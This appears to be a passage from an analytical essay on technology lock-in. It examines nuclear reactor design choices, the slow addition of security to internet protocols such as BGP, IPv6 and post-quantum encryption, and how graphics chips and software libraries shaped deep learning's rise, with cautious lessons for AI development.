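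Canada kept to heavy-water reactors. It had worked with heavy water since the Second World War and had plenty of uranium but no enrichment plant. Its state-owned developer concentrated on one design, the CANDU, and had a large public utility, Ontario Hydro, as a customer. Sweden, France and Britain built heavy-water prototypes in the 1960s, but none followed with a programme on Canada's scale. Canada's experience suggests that a single government can sustain a second technology if it pays for the learning itself.

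### Whether light water was worse

Cowan offers evidence on safety and reliability. When a light-water reactor loses its water, the chain reaction stops because the water is also the moderator, but radioactive decay keeps producing heat that can melt the core. A gas-graphite core heats up more slowly after losing its coolant because the graphite absorbs much of the heat, so operators have more time to respond.

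Cowan compares the reactors' reliability using load factors, which measure a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce if it always ran at full power. Up to 1987, heavy-water reactors averaged 73% and light-water reactors 63%, so a heavy-water plant produced about 16% more electricity than a light-water plant of the same size. But the figures don't adjust for differences in regulation. When Cowan counts each country once instead of each reactor, light water does much better, mainly because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, although heavy water stays ahead. Part of heavy water's advantage may therefore come from the way Canada ran its plants.

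Cowan accepts that nobody can prove light water inferior. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had survived, and this can't be determined because no other reactor type received comparable development. His evidence shows that heavy water and gas-graphite were credible rivals. *Technology lock-in accidents* goes further and calls the blocked alternatives safer and more economical, which his evidence doesn't establish.

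Gillespie and colleagues judge light-water reactors more favourably. They find that these were the most economical and reliable type in the AEC's experiments and demonstration plants, where the alternatives failed. They list 13 completed demonstration plants.

| Type | Plants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Light water | 8 | Seven entered service; Pathfinder never operated commercially |
| Sodium-graphite | 1 (Hallam) | Equipment failures; the AEC gave up on the type in 1964 |
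| Organic liquid | 1 (Piqua) | Started about two years late; the AEC ended support in 1963 |
| Sodium-cooled fast breeder | 1 (Fermi) | Core meltdown in 1966 |
| Heavy water | 1 (Carolinas-Virginia) | Delays and operating problems |
| High-temperature gas | 1 (Peach Bottom) | Completed in 1967, after the fixed-price sales had ended |

The failures were real, and a utility choosing in 1963 had good reasons to buy light water. But light water had eight plants, so Pathfinder's failure did not discredit it, whereas each rival had only one plant. This resembles Cowan's learning model, where a few bad trials end the testing of an option. Some of the trials were also poor tests. Hallam differed considerably from the successful experimental reactor it was meant to scale up. The AEC committed itself to Fermi before the licensing hearings were complete, although an earlier breeder had melted down in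 1955 and the AEC's own safety committee had advised more research.

The American programme also provides little evidence about gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors, the two rivals that matter most to Cowan's argument. It completed no gas-graphite plant of the British or French kind and only one heavy-water plant, while Canada went on to build heavy-water reactors that worked. The programme's results make it unlikely that American utilities knowingly passed over a better reactor, so the case for avoidable lock-in in the United States is weak. They do not settle whether Britain and France were right to switch to light water.

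Lock-in may also have reduced research into the safety of light-water reactors themselves. From about 1968, Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, put the division's resources into the sodium-cooled breeder. Rofer, who worked in a reactor division that closed as a result, says the national laboratories lost their work on alternative designs and their research on loss of coolant in light-water reactors. Naval reactors and Shippingport had run for a decade without serious trouble, which made it easy to believe that the safety problems were solved, but these small reactors were poor evidence about much larger ones near cities. Loss of coolant later led to the meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Rofer thinks continued research might have prevented both, though this is a guess.

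More recent assessments give little support to the idea that another reactor type is clearly safer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *“Advanced” Isn't Always Better* (2021) compares light-water reactors with three families of alternatives and rates the sodium-cooled and molten-salt designs significantly worse on safety. Sodium burns on contact with air or water, and molten-salt fuel is corrosive and continually gives off radioactive gases that the plant has to trap. The report finds too little information to judge high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, the nearest modern relatives of gas-graphite reactors. The fuel in these reactors holds in radioactive material up to about 1,600°C, but developers plan to leave out the leak-tight containment that light-water plants have.

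The Union of Concerned Scientists is also critical of today's light-water reactors, which it considers "far too vulnerable" to accidents like Fukushima. Its comparison of them with alternative designs rests mainly on qualitative judgement, because the alternatives have too little operating experience for equally rigorous studies. Light water's dominance partly caused that lack of experience, so the comparison cannot show that the alternatives would have remained worse with equal development. The study also leaves out conventional heavy-water reactors, which had the best load factors in Cowan's data.

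### The alternatives in 2026

According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, light-water reactors now also benefit from component suppliers, skilled workers, shared safety information and regulation that vendors of other types may not match for decades. Fuel is a particular difficulty because many new designs need uranium enriched to between 10 and 20%. A single small reactor could use several tons of it a year, but in 2021 the Union of Concerned Scientists put the expected supply from an American pilot plant at 900 kilograms a year.

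Even so, alternatives to light-water reactors are now being built. Breakthrough Journal reports that the only reactors under construction in the United States are small advanced ones: two Hermes reactors in Tennessee, the Natrium reactor in Wyoming and about half a dozen demonstration reactors in a federal pilot programme. Kairos Power's Hermes uses a molten-salt coolant, and TerraPower's Natrium uses sodium. In March 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave Natrium a construction permit, its first in more than forty years for a commercial reactor not cooled by light water. TerraPower broke ground in April.

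These projects show that American regulators will license other reactor types and that developers can find money for them, although the Department of Energy agreed to pay half of Natrium's cost. They don't yet show that the designs are safer or cheaper. The Union of Concerned Scientists rated some designs, including Natrium, significantly worse than light-water reactors on safety. Natrium is also running late. Its developers had planned to start it up between 2025 and 2027.

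### Using reactor history in arguments about AI

Writers on AI often cite nuclear history but seldom discuss the choice between reactor types. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works and groups them by topic: early attempts at control, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. Critics object to the comparison because AI is a general-purpose technology made largely of software, and because private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research. Hatz replies that nuclear history can still supply useful concepts and warnings, including about policies that would not work for AI. This is a reasonable defence of studying that history, but a claim that AI will follow the same path needs evidence from AI.

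*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025), one of the few works to draw on reactor design, proposes training AI on human values from the start. It compares safeguards added after training to the external safety devices on early reactors, and warns against waiting for AI's "Chernobyl moment". The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 used water as the coolant but graphite as the moderator, so it was not a light-water design. As the water boiled away, the graphite went on slowing neutrons while less water remained to absorb them, so the power rose. In a light-water reactor, the water is also the moderator, so boiling tends to slow the reaction.

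Chernobyl is therefore not an example of a dominant design shutting out a safer one, since the dominant design was safer in this respect. The search for inherently safe reactors was also already under way, as Alvin Weinberg and Irving Spiewak had published an article on them in *Science* two years before the accident. Lindberg, in *Nuclear Engineering International*, finds that nuclear accidents have not pushed governments or utilities towards other reactor types, and expects a loss of confidence in light water to end nuclear construction altogether. Aydin and colleagues are right that added safeguards can fail when the underlying design is dangerous, but reactor history gives little reason to expect that a disaster would make the industry switch to a safer design.

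The Navy's role is a sounder basis for comparison, because it doesn't depend on knowing which reactor was best. Rickover chose light water for a small vessel with a trained military crew. Utilities then built much larger versions near cities, where a compact core mattered less and the consequences of a meltdown were greater. Making the same argument about an AI design requires showing what its builders selected it for and how today's uses differ.

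Even if light water was the right choice, utilities ordered reactors too hastily. They committed themselves to plants several times larger than any that had run for a year, and treated other buyers' confidence as evidence. AI companies could make a similar mistake if they committed chips, data centres and staff to one kind of system before anyone had tested the alternatives at a comparable scale.

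Switching should be easier in AI in some ways. A reactor can run for 60 years, while AI developers replace their leading models within months and so often have a chance to change the design. They can also test a new architecture on a small network for far less than a demonstration reactor costs. But a small test may be a poor guide to full-size performance, as the utilities found when they went from 200-megawatt reactors to 926-megawatt ones.

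## Internet protocols and security added afterwards

A communications protocol is a shared set of rules for exchanging data, such as how to write an address or confirm that a message has arrived. It works only if the machines at both ends follow the same rules, so network effects are stronger for protocols than for keyboards or reactors. A utility could run a heavy-water reactor even if its neighbours ran light-water ones. The internet's main protocols date from a time when its few users mostly trusted one another, and engineers have spent decades trying to add security to them. Some of these additions spread within a few years, but others have hardly spread at all.

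### TCP/IP and its official rival

The internet runs on two protocols, known together as TCP/IP. IP carries data in packets, each labelled with a destination address. TCP puts the packets back in order and resends any that go missing. The US Defense Department paid to develop both protocols in the 1970s and required its research network, the ARPANET, to switch to them on 1 January 1983. The switch worked because the network had only a few hundred computers and an owner who could disconnect any that did not comply.

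The official alternative was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards that the International Organization for Standardization began in 1977. Many governments backed it, and from August 1990 US federal agencies had to specify it when they bought network equipment. By then TCP/IP was in wide use. The University of California, Berkeley had included it in its version of the Unix operating system since 1983, so universities got it at little cost while the OSI committees were still negotiating. OSI products arrived late, and their buyers found few other OSI users to connect to. The US government dropped its requirement in 1995.

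The internet would probably not have been safer if OSI had won. The OSI committees published their security architecture only in 1989, twelve years into the project. Part of their work also survives, since the certificates that browsers check today use X.509, a format from the directory standards developed alongside OSI.

David Clark, one of the internet's leading architects in the 1980s, listed the design goals of TCP/IP by priority in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols* (1988). The main goal was to connect existing networks. Next came keeping communication going when parts of the network failed, followed by support for many kinds of service and many kinds of network. Accounting for who used what came last, and security wasn't on the list. Clark explained that the order reflected military needs and that a different order would have produced a different network. As with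 Rickover's submarine reactor, civilians inherited a design that engineers had optimised for military use.

### IPv6 and address sharing

The internet's original addresses, known as IPv4, are 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. By 1990 engineers could see that the internet would need more, and in December 1995 they published the first specification of a successor, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses. According to *Ossification and the Internet* (2025), an article from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, the internet then had about 4.8 million connected devices. It now has 30 billion or more.

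A device that has only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that has only IPv4. A network that adopts IPv6 therefore has to keep running IPv4, and paying for it, until the others adopt IPv6 too. In the mid-1990s, equipment makers were struggling to meet consumer demand for IPv4 products, and APNIC suspects that they had no engineers to spare for IPv6.

Address sharing then removed most of the urgency of moving to IPv6. A home router has one public address and gives each device in the house a private one. When a laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's private address with its own public address, picks a port number to identify the connection, and records which device it belongs to. The reply comes back to that port, and the router uses the record to forward it to the laptop. There are 65,536 port numbers, so one public address can serve a whole household. Internet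 providers use the same method to share an address among many customers. A network can start sharing addresses without anyone else changing anything, whereas a full move to IPv6 requires others to change too. The internet kept growing after the central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011.

On 28 March 2026, Google measured IPv6 use among more than half of its users for the first time, at 50.1%. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reports the registry's own worldwide figure as 42%. Much of the difference probably comes from APNIC's method, which weights each country's result by its number of internet users.

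The registry denies that such slow progress is a failure. Established providers had already paid for IPv4 equipment and sensibly kept using it. Newcomers had no such investment, and some, such as the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio, found IPv6 cheaper. This convincingly explains each provider's decision, but it also describes lock-in, because those decisions have left the world running two systems at once. IPv4 is a stronger candidate for avoidable lock-in than the cases of Dvorak or heavy water, because engineers had specified IPv6 when the network was some 6,000 times smaller. It is less clear whether a joint switch was feasible in 1996, since by then nobody could order one as the Defense Department had in 1983.

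Address sharing also made other parts of the internet harder to change. The routers that do it rely on the port numbers in TCP and in UDP, a simpler protocol that doesn't check whether packets arrive. These routers generally drop packets of any other kind. Engineers wanted an alternative to TCP because a web page has many parts, and when these share one TCP connection, a single lost packet can hold them all up. QUIC, an alternative that Google originally developed, carries its own packets inside ordinary UDP packets, which existing equipment already forwards. Google could test it at scale because it owned both a popular browser and the servers at the other end.

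Old equipment hinders even QUIC. Apple's Safari browser checks whether a website supports QUIC by sending a new type of query to the Domain Name System (DNS). APNIC finds that around half of Safari users seem to get no answer, because many networks treat unfamiliar queries as attacks and block the replies.

### Routing on trust

The internet consists of about 77,000 separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A network announces a block of addresses to its neighbours. Each neighbour that passes the announcement on adds its own number to the path, and traffic follows that path in reverse. BGP has no built-in check that the first network holds the addresses. A network that announces someone else's block, by mistake or on purpose, can therefore receive traffic meant for the rightful holder.

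Engineers knew about this weakness early. *A path forward* (Clark, Testart and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 1982 warning about false messages in an earlier routing protocol. BGP dates from 1989. Its designers assumed that "everybody trusts each other", as Aftab Siddiqui of the Internet Society told *Communications of the ACM*.

The main repair has two parts, signing and checking. Suppose a bank holds a block of addresses and reaches the internet through network X. The bank signs a record stating that only X may announce its block, and publishes the record in a shared database. An attacker's network, Y, can still announce the same block. If it does, Y's neighbour, Z, has two routes to the bank. If Z checks announcements against the database, it discards Y's. Otherwise, it may choose Y's route, send its customers' traffic there and pass the false announcement on to other networks. The bank's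 customers may then end up connecting to the attacker, even though the bank has done everything it can.

Z has limited reason to check. Checking costs money, and a mistake in the database or in Z's own settings could cut its customers off from legitimate sites. Much of the benefit goes to the bank and to other networks. Signing is easier than checking and has spread further. Valid signed records covered 51% of announced IPv4 routes by May 2024, according to figures that Clark and colleagues cite from the US standards agency NIST.

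Protection lags well behind. In a 2026 article on routing security, Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues cite a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 36.2% did no origin checking and only 12.3% had full protection. Clark and colleagues give the same 12.3% figure for tests run between December 2021 and September 2023. The figure in the 2026 article seems to come from those tests, so the share may have risen since.

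Even if every network checked route origins, Y could still announce a false path that ends in X, as if Y were passing on X's route. The origin would match the signed record, so the route would pass the check. A stronger protocol, BGPsec, prevents this by having every network on the path add a signature that names the next one. The protection fails if any network on the path does not take part. If half of all networks used BGPsec and a route passed through four networks chosen at random, the chance that all four took part would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. With 90% adoption it would be about 66%. The first networks to adopt BGPsec would therefore pay for the extra computing and administration and get almost no benefit. Engineers completed the standard in 2017, but operators have barely deployed it.

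A weaker scheme may do better. Since December 2025, networks have been able to publish signed lists of their upstream providers, the networks they pay for access to the rest of the internet. Other networks can reject paths that conflict with these lists, even if many networks on the path have published nothing. Servillo and colleagues count 1,314 lists so far. They cite an analysis in which adoption by a few well-placed networks reduces the number of networks affected by one common type of routing error by up to 96%. They conclude that in routing, "good enough and deployable" beats stronger designs that need everyone to join.

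Large networks can put some pressure on the rest, but it has limits. Siddiqui told Communications of the ACM that smaller operators would have to correct their registry information if they wanted to connect directly to companies such as Netflix, Microsoft and Cloudflare. In 2011, Gill, Schapira and Goldberg simulated a plan in which regulators required a handful of the biggest providers to validate paths and prefer secure routes. In the simulation, the secure networks attracted traffic, and most others joined to win it back. Clark and colleagues note that follow-up work found a flaw in the plan, because providers earn money on traffic they send through paying customers and so would choose an insecure route through a customer over a secure one through an unpaid partner.

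### Web encryption

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, and lets the browser use a certificate to check that it has reached the right site. Netscape introduced the underlying encryption in the mid-1990s, but for nearly twenty years most sites used it only for passwords and payments, if at all. Certificates usually cost money, and site owners had to install and renew them by hand.

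HTTPS then spread quickly because a few organisations made it cheaper to use and put sites without it at a greater disadvantage. Cloudflare, whose servers sit between many websites and their visitors, began offering free certificates in 2014 (Cloudflare, 2026). Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, went further by automating the whole certificate process for any site.

| Date | Organisation | Step |
|---|---|---|
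| 2014 | Cloudflare | Free certificates for the sites it serves |
| August 2014 | Google Search | A small ranking advantage for HTTPS pages |
| December 2015 | Let's Encrypt | Free, automated certificates for the public |
| January 2017 | Google Chrome | A "Not secure" label on unencrypted pages that ask for passwords or card numbers |
| July 2018 | Google Chrome | The same label on all unencrypted pages |

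At the end of 2015, about 40% of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted. Let's Encrypt put the share at 58% in June 2017 and 81% in February 2020. The steps came too close together to separate their effects, but the search ranking was probably not decisive by itself, since Google said at first that it affected fewer than 1% of searches. The free certificates removed the main expense, and the browser warnings gave even sites that held nothing secret a reason to switch.

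HTTPS also had an advantage over secure routing because only the browser and the website have to support it. The networks between them don't have to change to carry encrypted data. A shop that adopted HTTPS in 2015 protected its customers that day, even if no other shop did.

Encryption has also made insecure routing less dangerous, because an attacker who diverts a connection usually can't read it. But routing still needs to be secured, because an attacker can exploit it to obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's site, as Huston describes in *Why is Securing the Internet’s Routing System so hard?* Before issuing a certificate, an authority often checks that the applicant controls the site's name by looking it up online, and an attacker who diverts that lookup can answer it falsely.

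### The post-quantum migration

Internet encryption is going through another large change because a powerful enough quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that protect most connections. NIST has published post-quantum standards based on problems thought to be hard for quantum computers. In December 2026, advances in AI made the change more urgent.

Anthropic (2026) disclosed on 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to migrate their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years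 earlier than previously planned.

On 2 December, the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, advised operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their migration to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed faster adoption in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

For each secure connection, the browser and the website agree on a secret key, and the website proves its identity with a certificate. The migration has moved much faster for key agreement than for certificates. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network now use post-quantum key agreement, up from just over 65% in April. All of those connections still rely on older cryptography for the certificate.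 The 73% excludes any second connection from Cloudflare to the website's own server, which may use older methods.

Key agreement was the easier part to upgrade, for much the same reasons as HTTPS. Cloudflare switched on the post-quantum version for all its sites in 2022, and recent versions of Chrome, Edge and Firefox support it, so most people got it through an ordinary software update. It protects a connection as soon as both the browser and the server support it, and until then they can fall back on the older method. This protection is useful now, even though no quantum computer can yet break the old keys, because spies are already storing encrypted data to read later.

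Moving early also carries little risk. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* explains that the usual method combines an established algorithm with a new one, so an attacker would have to break both. This precaution already looks sensible. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that other work by Anthropic has weakened the mathematical case for two of the new standards, including the one used for key agreement, although it does not break either in practice.

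Certificates are harder to upgrade, partly because post-quantum signatures are large and a certificate may come with several of them, which adds data to the start of every connection. Cloudflare plans to be ready to issue a more compact kind by March 2027, but Chrome's developers must approve Cloudflare as an issuer before the browser will trust its certificates. A new certificate also gives limited protection while browsers still accept old ones, because an attacker who can break the old signatures could forge an old-style certificate for a site that has already upgraded. More generally, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), organisations must eventually disable the old cryptography, or attackers can force connections back onto it. Browser makers can refuse old certificates, but doing so too early would cut their users off from every site that has not upgraded.

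Governments can compel some of the remaining users to switch. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, and Otto reports that an executive order has moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Purchasing rules matter most for hardware, because the NSA warns that the signatures a device uses to verify its own basic software may be impossible to update after purchase. A device bought with older signatures may therefore need replacing.

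### Conditions for a late fix

These cases differ in whether the first adopter benefits if no one else follows, whether the fix works when only some have adopted it, and whether anyone can require the others to adopt it.

| Change | Gain to a lone adopter | Works when partly adopted | Who can compel others | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP/IP on the ARPANET | Little | Poorly | The Defense Department | Complete within months |
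| IPv6 | Little, except for new networks | Yes, alongside IPv4 | Nobody worldwide | 42–50% after 30 years |
| Signed routes and origin checks | Little | Partly | Large networks, to a degree | 51% of routes signed; 12.3% of networks fully protected |
| BGPsec | Almost none | No | Nobody worldwide | Almost none |
| HTTPS | Immediate | Yes | Browser makers | About 40% to 81% of page loads in just over four years |
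| Post-quantum key agreement | Immediate | Yes | Governments, for their own systems | 73% of human connections to Cloudflare |
| Post-quantum certificates | Little until browsers refuse old ones | Partly | Browser makers | Barely begun |

Huston similarly lists piecemeal deployment and clear advantages for early adopters among the things that help a new internet technology. Compulsion is the least reliable of the three conditions. It was enough for the ARPANET, which was small and had one owner, but OSI failed despite the American government's purchasing rule. Browser warnings worked for HTTPS partly because free certificates had already made compliance easy. Working under partial adoption isn't enough either if adopters gain little from moving first, as with IPv6. The ranking is tentative because it rests on only seven cases, and particularly because HTTPS met all three conditions at once.

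The successful fixes also relied on the web's concentration among a few browser makers and hosting companies, which can change the software that most people use. Routing security depends instead on tens of thousands of separate operators. Dominant platforms have an advantage here because their owners can get a security fix to nearly everyone quickly, although they can also hold one back. For newer protocols, including those that connect AI agents, security is easiest to add before thousands of independent operators depend on the first version.

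## Graphics chips and the rise of deep learning

Researchers can try a new kind of AI without everyone else adopting it, unlike a new internet protocol, but they need chips and software that can run it at a useful speed. Neural networks lacked both for decades, until the video-game industry happened to supply the chips. Companies have since built chips and software specifically for neural networks, which makes it hard to tell how much of deep learning's success comes from the method and how much from the tools.

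### Why graphics chips suited neural networks

A neural network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose one layer of a network takes in 1,000 numbers and produces 1,000 outputs. To get each output, the computer multiplies every input by its own adjustable weight and adds up the results. That takes 1,000 multiplications per output, so a million for the layer, and 100 million for a batch of 100 images. None of these multiplications depends on the result of another, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could do them all at once.

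An ordinary processor, or CPU, carries out varied instructions largely one after another and fetches its data from memory through a single channel. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) explains that large matrix multiplications quickly fill that channel, so researchers couldn't train networks with many layers on CPUs. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has many simple arithmetic units that work in parallel, because drawing a game means doing the same calculation for every point on the screen. In the 2000s, researchers began to run neural networks on GPUs. Hooker reports that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores for a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

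The turning point was the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a deep network trained on two GPUs. The right category was missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the next best entry. AlexNet's main components were decades old. Researchers had been using backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, on similar image networks since 1989. But AlexNet needed ImageNet's million or so labelled photographs as well as fast chips, and its predecessors had lacked both.

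### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Early hardware and software did not suit neural networks. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as facts and logical rules. The field's standard programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were good for writing rules but awkward for writing neural networks. Several of the special-purpose computers of the 1980s were also designed mainly for logic. Engineers built some chips for neural networks, but these were expensive and had no consumer market to fund improved versions. Gamers later provided such a market for GPUs.

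This history shows that unsuitable hardware can hide a good idea for decades. People who decided in the 1980s that deep networks didn't work were right about the machines they had, and their results discouraged further trials, much as in Cowan's model of options that are never tried again. But symbolic AI lost its lead even though it had the programming languages, the trained students and most of the researchers. It was never locked in, in the strict sense, because a researcher could buy a graphics card and benefit at once, whatever colleagues did.

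The delay probably could not have been avoided either. Essays published in the 1980s had already argued that neural networks needed massively parallel machines. But Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes $30–80 million and two to three years, and few investors would have funded that for a method with no proven use.

Hooker worries that chips are now deliberately designed to favour neural networks. Her example is the capsule network, a design meant to recognise objects from unfamiliar angles. In 2019, Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have succeeded on better-suited chips, and Hooker admits that such questions are hard to answer.

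Chip designers do respond to researchers. Hooker expected new chips to support networks with most of their weights removed, and some chips that did so were already on sale when she wrote. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write software for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, to help create a market for them. This seems most likely to work for ideas close to the mainstream. According to Hooker, a chip has to stay useful for more than three years to pay off, so designers prefer operations they know customers will still want.

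### How the lead reinforced itself

In an article for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe the resulting loop. Researchers restate their problems as chains of matrix multiplications because existing software already runs these quickly. The methods they develop this way become popular, and companies then design chips around them. Software libraries are the clearest case of increasing returns here, because when one user fixes a bug or speeds up a function, later users get the improvement without doing any extra work.

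Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems, can have a similar effect. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that benchmarks and particular types of model reinforce each other. Methods that could learn from a million labelled photographs did well on ImageNet, and their success encouraged researchers to build more tests of that kind.

Money and staff followed. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that 70% of new AI PhD graduates go straight into industry. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises a study of 143,000 AI researchers by Jurowetzki and colleagues, which found that researchers' work became less novel the longer they spent in companies. Some of this decline may reflect what companies allow them to publish. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable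 AI models produced in 2025, of which 87 came from companies alone and one from universities alone.

Like popularity, hiring and investment are weak evidence of lock-in by themselves.

### Whether research has narrowed

If the loop is strong, AI research should have become less varied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) tested this in *A narrowing of AI research?*, using papers from the preprint site arXiv. They identified the AI papers among the 1.84 million posted there up to August 2020 and used software to group the words in their abstracts into more than 550 topics.

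The study measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends on how evenly papers are spread across topics, so four topics with 25% of the papers each score higher than one topic with 70% and three with 10% each. Weitzman diversity depends on how different the topics are and ignores how many papers each has, so a few papers on unusual topics can keep it high. The Rao–Stirling index combines the two and rises most when papers spread across topics that have little in common.

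Balance and the Rao–Stirling index rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017, while Weitzman diversity levelled off earlier. Deep learning therefore seems to have made AI research more varied at first, as people applied it to new problems. "Stagnation" describes the later years better than "narrowing". The measures can miss a convergence of methods, because papers that use the same kind of network for medicine, driving and translation count as work on different topics.

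Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015. Papers with company authors were less diverse on all nine versions of the measures. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Only five of the 18 estimates of how being a company affects an organisation's diversity were more than twice their standard error, although all five were negative. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest institutions, alongside Google and Microsoft.

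Papers with company authors received an average of 26.5 citations, against 13.6 for other papers. They still received about twice as many after adjusting for topic, year and number of institutions. Companies could be steering the field this way, but the study doesn't show that anyone changed topic because of them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that industry-funded papers cite each other only 2% more often than they cite other work.

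More recent studies find clearer narrowing, but in computer science as a whole. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the vocabulary of pairs of papers and found that computer science papers grew steadily more alike from 2015 to 2025, though slightly more slowly after 2021. Physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, measured how unevenly 7.2 million papers used keywords, on a scale where 0 means perfectly even. The figure stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 by 2025. If they are right, attention narrowed after the transformer appeared in 2017, not when GPUs made deep learning practical in 2012.

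Lu and colleagues also report that AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025. That growth could make computer science more uniform even if AI research stayed as varied as before. They argue that each breakthrough uses up the ideas the next one would need. This claim is much more speculative because they count each noun in an abstract as an idea, and they accept that the period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion.

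*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) examined 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword. By 2025 the number was 3,720, about 19% of that year's total. Papers without such a keyword nearly doubled over the same three years, from about 8,400 to 16,000, so other subjects did not lose researchers even though their share fell. The number of researchers matters more than their share for keeping a neglected approach going. But many of these other papers also use neural networks, so they show more variety in subject than in method.

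### Moving software between chips

Researchers can directly measure how hard it is to move software from one type of chip to another. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues tested three libraries for writing neural networks. They ran a sample of more than 60 functions from each library, including some of its most popular ones, on an Nvidia GPU and a Google TPU.

| Library | Functions that failed at least partly on the GPU | Functions that failed at least partly on the TPU |
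|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

Of the PyTorch functions that worked on both chips, 81% took more than ten times as long on the TPU. One sorting function took 948 milliseconds instead of 0.16, about 6,000 times as long. Convolution, the main operation in image networks like AlexNet, took only one and a half times as long. This contrast fits Hooker's argument, but popular functions were not generally more reliable. Among PyTorch's twenty most-used functions, 46% failed at least partly on the TPU.

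The tests may overstate the slowdown for a long training run, because TPU software takes time to prepare a function before first running it. The JAX results suggest that the library was a bigger obstacle than the chip. A team with JAX code could have switched chips fairly easily, but a team with years of PyTorch code would have had to rewrite a lot of it. The tests used software versions from 2022 and 2023, so the exact failure rates are out of date.

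### The case that deep learning won on merit

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known rival explanation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. On this view, deep learning "won fair and square", as Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg put it for SIGARCH. In chess, deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook hand-written rules about words and sounds. Go and computer vision followed the same pattern.

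The range of examples makes this argument persuasive. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer, used custom chess chips, and early speech recognisers ran on ordinary computers, so a lucky match between neural networks and graphics chips can't explain their success.

The record of scaling supports Sutton too. The SIGARCH article cites research in which doubling the computation lowered a language model's prediction error by around 5%. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would lower the error by about 40%. Companies could also estimate the gain before they paid for a larger model, which few other approaches allowed. Hooker was sceptical in 2020, when she compared scaling up neural networks to building "a ladder to the moon". Models have since grown much larger and far more capable than the ones she was writing about, so her scepticism now looks mistaken.

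Sutton's argument does not specify what kind of computing power becomes cheap. According to Hooker, processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010, yet deep networks remained a minority interest for most of that time because CPUs handled them poorly. A method can only take advantage of more computation if the available chips perform its operations efficiently. The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to, because Sutton explains well why learning from data beat hand-written rules, and Hooker explains well why deep learning took until 2012 to do it.

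It is harder to judge whether deep learning would beat methods that need different chips, since none of them has had comparable investment. If a GPU reaches 50% of its top speed on a standard network but only 5% on a rival, the rival must use a tenth as many operations to cost the same. Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing the number of operations each method needs, as well as the time and money. A rival that needs fewer operations but more time is probably running on unsuitable hardware, and may be worth designing a chip for.

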